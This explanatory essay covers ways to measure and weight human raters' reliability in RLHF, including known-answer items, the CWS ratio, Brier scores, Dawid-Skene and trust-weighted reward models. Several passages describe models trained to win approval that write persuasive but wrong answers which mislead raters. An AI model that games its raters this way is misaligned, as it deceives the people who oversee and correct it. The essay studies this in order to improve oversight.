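Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. Novices can use them without having the expert's knowledge, because a claim that only experts can assess today may be easy for anyone to check later. Few people can work out whether there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone standing in the street there on that day will know. Likewise, people who can't repair an air conditioner can see whether the repair worked.

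Much of this evidence becomes weaker when a model has learned to win raters' approval. Arguments are weakened most, because a language model can write a fluent reply to any objection, whether or not its original answer was right. Goldman already warned that quick, smooth replies may reflect debating skill or coaching. Agreement among experts doesn't help if they were all persuaded by the same text. Credentials are still evidence of expertise, but a persuasive answer can mislead even a qualified physician. Knowing that a model was rewarded for approval in training gives a novice reason for caution, but doesn't help them choose between two models trained the same way. Track records are weakened least, as long as past answers are checked against something other than approval.

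Credentials and reputation can be poor evidence of accuracy even when nobody is trying to persuade. For *Expert Status and Performance* (2011), Burgman, McBride and colleagues ran six workshops for 123 experts in fields such as medicine and ecology. Participants rated how well they expected themselves and their colleagues to do on factual questions about their field. They largely agreed about who would do well, even in groups where most people had just met and had introduced themselves for about a minute. People with more years of experience got higher ratings. But the ratings did not significantly predict who gave the most accurate answers in any of the workshops.

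Each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions, so it could easily have missed a modest link between reputation and accuracy. Across the six workshops, highly rated people were slightly more accurate, with an average correlation of about 0.2. That would make reputation a better guide to accuracy than nothing, but a much worse one than the participants expected.

### Testing raters on known answers

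A developer can build a track record for a rater in an afternoon with known-answer items:

1. Collect some sound and some unsound outputs. The developer might know which are which because events have since settled the question, because someone planted the errors, or because several experts checked the work with plenty of time.
2. Hide these items among ordinary ones, so that raters don't take special care with them.
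3. Calculate two figures for each rater, the share of sound items approved and the share of unsound items approved, which is the false positive rate.

A single accuracy score can make a useless strategy look good. In the DeepFact experiment, for example, a rater who called every claim "unsupported" would have scored higher than the specialists did on their own.

Short tests also give imprecise estimates. If a rater approves three of 20 unsound items, the measured false positive rate is 15%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 38%. If the rater approves 30 of 200, the measured rate is the same, but the interval runs from about 10% to 21%. A developer who wants to be 95% confident that the rate is below 1% needs about 300 unsound items, and the rater must reject them all.

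The method assumes that the test items resemble the outputs that raters will judge. A number altered by a researcher may be easier or harder to notice than a model's mistake in a plausible argument. The developer also needs new items whenever the model changes. If the answer key is wrong, the best raters will lose marks for disagreeing with it.

### Discrimination divided by inconsistency

*Performance-based assessment of expertise* points out that known answers are seldom available in the fields where experts work, which is why people need experts there. The psychologists David Weiss and James Shanteau therefore proposed a measure that needs no answer key, the Cochran-Weiss-Shanteau (CWS) ratio, also named after the statistician William Cochran:

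CWS = variation across different items / variation across repeats of the same item

Suppose three raters each score a poor, a mediocre and a good answer from 0 to 10, then score them all again after they have forgotten their first scores.

| Answer | Careful rater | Erratic rater | Consistently wrong rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor | 2, 3 | 4, 6 | 8, 9 |
| Middling | 5, 6 | 5, 7 | 5, 6 |
| Good | 8, 9 | 8, 6 | 2, 3 |
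| CWS ratio | 36 | 1 | 36 |

The careful rater's average scores are 2.5, 5.5 and 8.5, which have a variance of 9. Multiplying by two, because each answer was scored twice, gives a numerator of 18. The two scores for each answer are one point apart, so their variance is 0.5. This is the denominator, and 18 / 0.5 is 36. The erratic rater's averages differ less and the repeat scores differ more, so the ratio is 2 / 2, or 1. With many items, someone who scored at random would also get about 1.

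The ratio is better than a test of consistency alone, such as the accreditation test for wine judges, because raters no longer benefit from giving everything the same score. But a consistently wrong rater scores as well as a careful one, so someone who reliably rewards confident mistakes could look like an expert.

Weiss, Brennan and colleagues (2009) accept in *Criteria for performance evaluation* that a high CWS ratio doesn't guarantee correct judgments. They tested how closely the ratio follows accuracy on two tasks where accuracy could be measured. Twenty students did mental arithmetic under time pressure, and 12 golfers putted from nine positions. People's ranks by CWS and by accuracy had a correlation of 0.46 for arithmetic and 0.68 for putting. The ratio may follow accuracy less closely when people judge AI output, because AI output can make a wrong answer look attractive and these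 tasks weren't designed to do that.

Weiss and colleagues also cite a study of simulated air traffic control, in which the ratio fell as controllers handled more aircraft. The ratio kept rising with training long after the number of accidents had stopped falling, so it may detect differences that cruder measures miss.

In *Measuring expertise in weather-related aeronautical risk perception*, Pauley, O'Hare and Wiggins asked qualified pilots, student pilots and geography students to rate how risky it would be to fly in various weather conditions. The three groups' ratios did not differ significantly, and flight experience made no difference. Either the ratio failed to detect the pilots' skill, or flying had not made them better at this judgment. Known correct answers would have helped to show which explanation was right.

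### Scoring a rater's confidence

A rater who says "probably sound" gives a developer more information than one who only approves or rejects, but only if the rater's confidence is a good guide to whether the output is sound. The Brier score tests this. The rater gives a probability that each output is sound. The scorer subtracts 1 from that probability if the output was sound or 0 if it wasn't, squares the result, and averages the squares over all the outputs. A lower score is better, and 0 is perfect.

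| Answer | Sound? | Cautious rater | Squared error | Overconfident rater | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.9 | 0.01 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 2 | Yes | 0.8 | 0.04 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 3 | No | 0.7 | 0.49 | 1.0 | 1 |
| 4 | No | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.0 | 0 |
| 5 | No | 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.0 | 0 |
| Brier score | | | 0.148 | | 0.200 |

Both raters lean the wrong way on the third answer and the right way on the other four. The cautious rater scores better because they were less sure about the third.

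Raters do best under this rule by reporting how confident they really are. A well-calibrated rater who is 70% sure that an answer is sound can expect a squared error of 0.21 if they say 70%, but 0.30 if they say 100%.

The score combines calibration with discrimination. Two of the five answers are sound, so a rater who said 40% every time would be perfectly calibrated but never separate a sound answer from an unsound one. That rater would score 0.24, barely better than the 0.25 for always saying 50%. Five items are far too few to measure calibration. To find out whether "90% sure" means 90%, a developer needs an answer key and many answers to which the rater gave that probability.

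*How generalizable is good judgment?* (Mellers, Baker and colleagues, 2017) describes tournaments in which thousands of people forecast political events for a US intelligence research agency. Each year the organizers picked the most accurate 2% and called them superforecasters. They stayed accurate in later rounds, unlike the best wine judges at the California State Fair, so their early success was not just luck. Working in elite teams after their selection may also have helped them stay accurate. None was an expert in the subjects of the questions, which covered too much for anyone to master. On the same questions, their Brier scores were roughly 30% better than those of professional intelligence analysts, according to a study that Mellers and colleagues cite.

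### When many raters are better than one

If eleven raters are each right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent, the majority will be right about 75% of the time. The calculation adds up the probabilities that 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 or all 11 of them are right:

P = Σ C(11, k) × 0.6^k × 0.4^(11 − k), for k from 6 to 11, ≈ 0.75

C(11, k) is the number of ways to choose which k raters are right. With 101 such raters, the majority would be right about 98% of the time.

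When an output is misleading, the same arithmetic makes larger groups of raters less accurate. If the output's confident tone lowers each rater's chance of being right to 40%, the majority of eleven will be right about 25% of the time, and the majority of 101 about 2% of the time. Suppose that a quarter of a model's outputs mislead raters this way. Eleven raters will then reach the right verdict on about 63% of all outputs. Adding raters can't raise that above 75%, because a large group's majority will be wrong about nearly every misleading output. These errors can't be detected from the vote count, since the majorities are just as large when they are wrong.

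Goldman objects to counting experts because they may not have formed their opinions independently. He argues that if one expert already believes a claim, a second expert's agreement adds evidence only if the second is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. If a follower repeats 80% of a guru's claims, whether true or false, the follower's agreement leaves the odds that a claim is true unchanged (80/80 = 1). If the follower would repeat 80% of the true claims but only 40% of the false ones, agreement doubles those odds (80/40 = 2).

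Replying in *When experts disagree*, Coady agrees that siding with the larger number of experts is often a bad idea, but argues that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof depends on an illegitimate assumption. A follower's agreement could still be informative if, for example, people tend to choose reliable gurus. But this is little help to a developer whose raters all found the same paragraph convincing, because none of them chose it for its reliability.

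Raters' skill can also matter more than their number. If raters make mistakes independently, the answer of one who is right 90% of the time should prevail even when five who are right 60% of the time all disagree. The one rater's judgment multiplies the odds in favor of that answer by 9, while the other five together multiply the odds against it by only about 7.6. Similarly, an expert who is right 80% of the time would be more accurate than the majority of eleven novices who are each right 60% of the time, and would cost less if the expert's fee were under eleven times a novice's.

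There is good evidence that weighting by tested skill works. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, analysed data from 530 experts who had estimated 580 quantities in their own fields. The true values were already known or became known later, so the researchers could score each expert. Giving more weight to the better performers made the combined estimates more accurate than weighting everyone equally. Known answers may not always be necessary. Mellers and colleagues cite several studies in which giving more weight to forecasters whose probabilities were logically consistent made the combined forecast over 30% more accurate than a simple average.

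### Estimating accuracy without an answer key

*Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm* (Dawid and Skene, 1979) presents a method for estimating how often people make mistakes in patients' records when nobody knows the correct entries. The method infers each rater's accuracy from the pattern of agreement between raters.

Suppose that three raters are right 90%, 80% and 60% of the time, make independent mistakes, and are as accurate on sound outputs as on unsound ones. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so the 90% and 80% raters will agree on 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 74%, of the outputs. The 90% and 60% raters will agree on 58%, and the 80% and 60% raters on 56%. Someone who saw only these three agreement rates could work out the raters' accuracies by assuming that most raters do better than chance, because the only other accuracies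 that would produce the same rates are 10%, 20% and 40%.

With more raters and more kinds of answer, a computer reaches an estimate in steps. *DAiSEE* (2016), for example, used them to combine viewers' judgments of whether people in short videos looked bored, confused, engaged or frustrated:

1. Estimate the correct label for each item, for instance by majority vote.
2. Mark each rater against those labels to estimate how often they make each kind of mistake.
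3. Estimate the labels again, giving more weight to raters who seem more accurate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimates settle.

The result can go against the majority. If half of all outputs are sound, and the 90% rater approves one that the other two reject, the odds that it is sound are 9 to 6 (4 × 1.5), or 1.5 to 1.

Dawid-Skene can be much more accurate than majority vote when raters differ in skill. *Machine Learning for Coding Retail Product Names to Consumer-Price Categories* (2026) simulated twelve raters: five experts, five mediocre raters and two adversaries. With three ratings per item, majority vote got 81.2% of the labels right and Dawid-Skene got 88.2%. With seven ratings, the figures were 91.0% and 97.0%. Replacing the two adversaries with mediocre raters cut the advantage to about three points. Because the raters were simulated, these results don't show how well the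 method works when the same confident paragraph misleads several people.

*Detecting adversaries in Crowdsourcing* (2021) states the method's assumptions that each rater behaves the same way throughout and that raters' mistakes are independent once the true answer is fixed. Errors that most raters share break the second assumption. For example, suppose ten people rate 100 outputs and all judge 80 of them correctly. The other 20 are unsound but well written, and seven raters approve all of them while three experts reject them.

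| Raters | True accuracy | Accuracy against the majority's verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Seven misled raters | 80% | 100% |
| Three experts | 100% | 80% |

The first step labels the 20 bad outputs as sound. The second marks the experts wrong on those outputs, where only they were right, and the third reduces their weight. More rounds won't correct this, because if raters made mistakes independently, three people would be more likely than seven to all make the same 20 mistakes. The method therefore treats the three experts as the ones who are wrong.

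Known-answer items can solve this problem if they include misleading outputs, because they show that the experts were right. Collecting more ratings from similar people can't solve it. The method also assumes that there is a correct answer. If applied to the psychiatrists who disagreed on principle about disclaimers, it would count the minority view as error.

### How developers recruit and check raters

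In 2022, OpenAI described how it had screened its InstructGPT contractors. Applicants ranked some outputs and flagged sensitive content in others, and OpenAI compared their answers with those of its researchers. Applicants also answered some sensitive prompts and said which groups' sensitive content they felt able to recognize. OpenAI looked for about 75% agreement with its researchers and an average score of 6 out of 7 for the written answers. This was a sensible way to find people who would apply the company's standards, but an applicant who noticed an error that the researchers had missed would have lost marks.

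By 2025, developers were also hiring many specialists. For HealthBench, OpenAI recruited 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries. For GDPval, a test of AI on professional tasks, it required experts to have at least four years' experience in the occupation, and they averaged 14 years. These credentials don't measure whether people can catch a model's mistakes. Some researchers also test the skill they need. Russell and colleagues tested their readers before relying on them to detect AI text, and Huang and colleagues tested raters with hidden items whose answers were known.

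Specialists are expensive. Mercor, which recruits them for AI developers, said in October 2025 that it paid an average of more than $85 an hour. At that rate, the 469 hours scientists spent on Kim and colleagues' study of AI reviewers would cost about $40,000. Few developers publish what they spend on raters. Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, put the total cost of developing Thomson Reuters' models at about $40 million. That includes staff, computing and outside companies as well as experts' pay, so it is only a loose upper limit on what the experts cost. The final training run for the larger model cost less than $450,000, so a company that starts from an existing model could easily spend more on experts' time than on training.

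Raters may also hand the work to a chatbot. In 2023, Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarize medical abstracts, and estimated that 33–46% had used a language model. The figure may not apply to rating, because choosing between two answers takes less effort than writing a summary and because chatbots have become far more common since. Raters who all consult the same model are like Goldman's followers, because their agreement adds almost no evidence beyond the model's answer. Ordinary known-answer items won't catch them if the model answers those items correctly. A developer could include items that popular chatbots are known to get wrong, and look for raters who make the same mistakes.

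Working conditions could create shared errors too. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer different answers, such as those offering strong emotional validation. If many raters work under the same strain, averaging their ratings will not remove the shift, and a reward model could learn it. They have a plan to test this hypothesis but no results yet. A developer could look for such a shift with little extra work by showing raters the same pairs of answers at the start and end of a difficult assignment.

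### Sending each question to the right rater

Suppose an accountant judges tax answers with 90% accuracy and medical answers with 60%, while a nurse does the reverse. If a developer assigns them an equal mix of tax and medical questions at random, they will be right 75% of the time. Sending each question to the right person raises that to 90% without paying for more ratings. But the developer has to know who is good at what, and testing each rater on each subject takes many questions with known answers.

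In *The Expertise Problem* (2022), Daniels-Koch and Freedman pointed out that standard RLHF methods treated all judgments as if they came from one person, even though a judgment's value depends on both the rater and the question. They simulated teachers with different specialities and tested ways of choosing whom to ask. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues, 2026) notes that these methods relied on knowing each teacher's expertise in advance. Estimating that expertise from the teachers' answers remained a separate problem.

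Barnett and colleagues (2023) likewise assumed that they knew how reliable each teacher was, and calculated that a less reliable teacher's answer would often be the most informative. A perfect teacher always chooses the better of two outputs, even when it is only slightly better. A less reliable one makes more mistakes when the outputs are close, so repeated answers also show how big the difference is. This works only if the mistakes follow that pattern. A rater who prefers a bad answer because it sounds authoritative makes it look better than it is.

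More recent methods estimate reliability during training. According to Hosseini and colleagues, one by Czempin and colleagues (2025) learns how each rater's expertise varies with the question. It assumes that nobody is systematically wrong, and uses a small set of trusted judgments to choose the final model. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) describes a program that estimated each simulated trainer's reliability as feedback arrived, and requested feedback only on the actions it was least certain about. It learned faster in most of the tests, which included simple games and controlling the blood sugar of simulated diabetic patients. For written answers, this approach would save experts' time but could miss mistakes made with high confidence, because it would not request feedback on them.

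### Trusting, ignoring or inverting a rater

A rater who is wrong most of the time can be useful if the errors are consistent. The university instructors who identified machine translations only 28% of the time would have been right 72% of the time if someone had reversed their answers. Hosseini and colleagues designed a method that learns from the ratings themselves whether to trust, ignore or reverse each rater's answers.

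An ordinary reward model predicts raters' choices from the gap between two outputs' scores. The new method multiplies that gap by a trust value for each rater:

probability of choosing the higher-scoring output = 1 / (1 + e^(−trust × gap))

A trust value of 1 gives the ordinary prediction, which is 73% for a score gap of 1. A trust value of 0 gives 50%, so the rater's choices have no effect on the scores. A trust value of −1 gives 27%, and a choice against an output raises that output's score. Training adjusts the scores and the trust values together. Dawid and Skene's method normally relies on raters judging the same items, but this method doesn't need raters to judge the same pairs.

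As with the three raters' rates of agreement, however, there are always two solutions, because reversing every score and every trust value leaves all the predictions unchanged. Hosseini and colleagues deal with this by starting with equal scores and the same positive trust in everyone, so that the majority determines the direction of the first step. They then ran 200 simulations for each of several groups. The method found the right direction every time when three raters were reliable and one always leaned the wrong way. When only one was reliable and the other three leaned the wrong way, it never found the right direction and inverted the reliable rater's judgments.

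The new method brought large benefits when most raters were reliable. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to sweep an object into a hole, and one of the four raters gave reversed feedback. The new method succeeded about 85% of the time, while a standard method that trusted all raters equally hardly learned the task. A consistently reversed rater was often more useful than one who answered at random, because random answers contain no information.

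All these raters were simulated, and real ones are unlikely to be wrong so consistently. People misled by a confident tone will usually be right about plain answers and wrong about persuasive ones. A single trust value can't describe both, and inverting such a rater's judgments would also reverse the correct ones. In the simulations, a rater who was reversed only some of the time got a trust value near zero or slightly positive, so the method lost much of what that rater knew.

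Hosseini and colleagues suggest that future versions could use outside evidence to determine whether the scores should be reversed. Items with known answers could provide that evidence. Even a few dozen would show whether the raters the method treats as reliable are the ones who reject unsound work, provided that some of the unsound items are as persuasive as the model's own.
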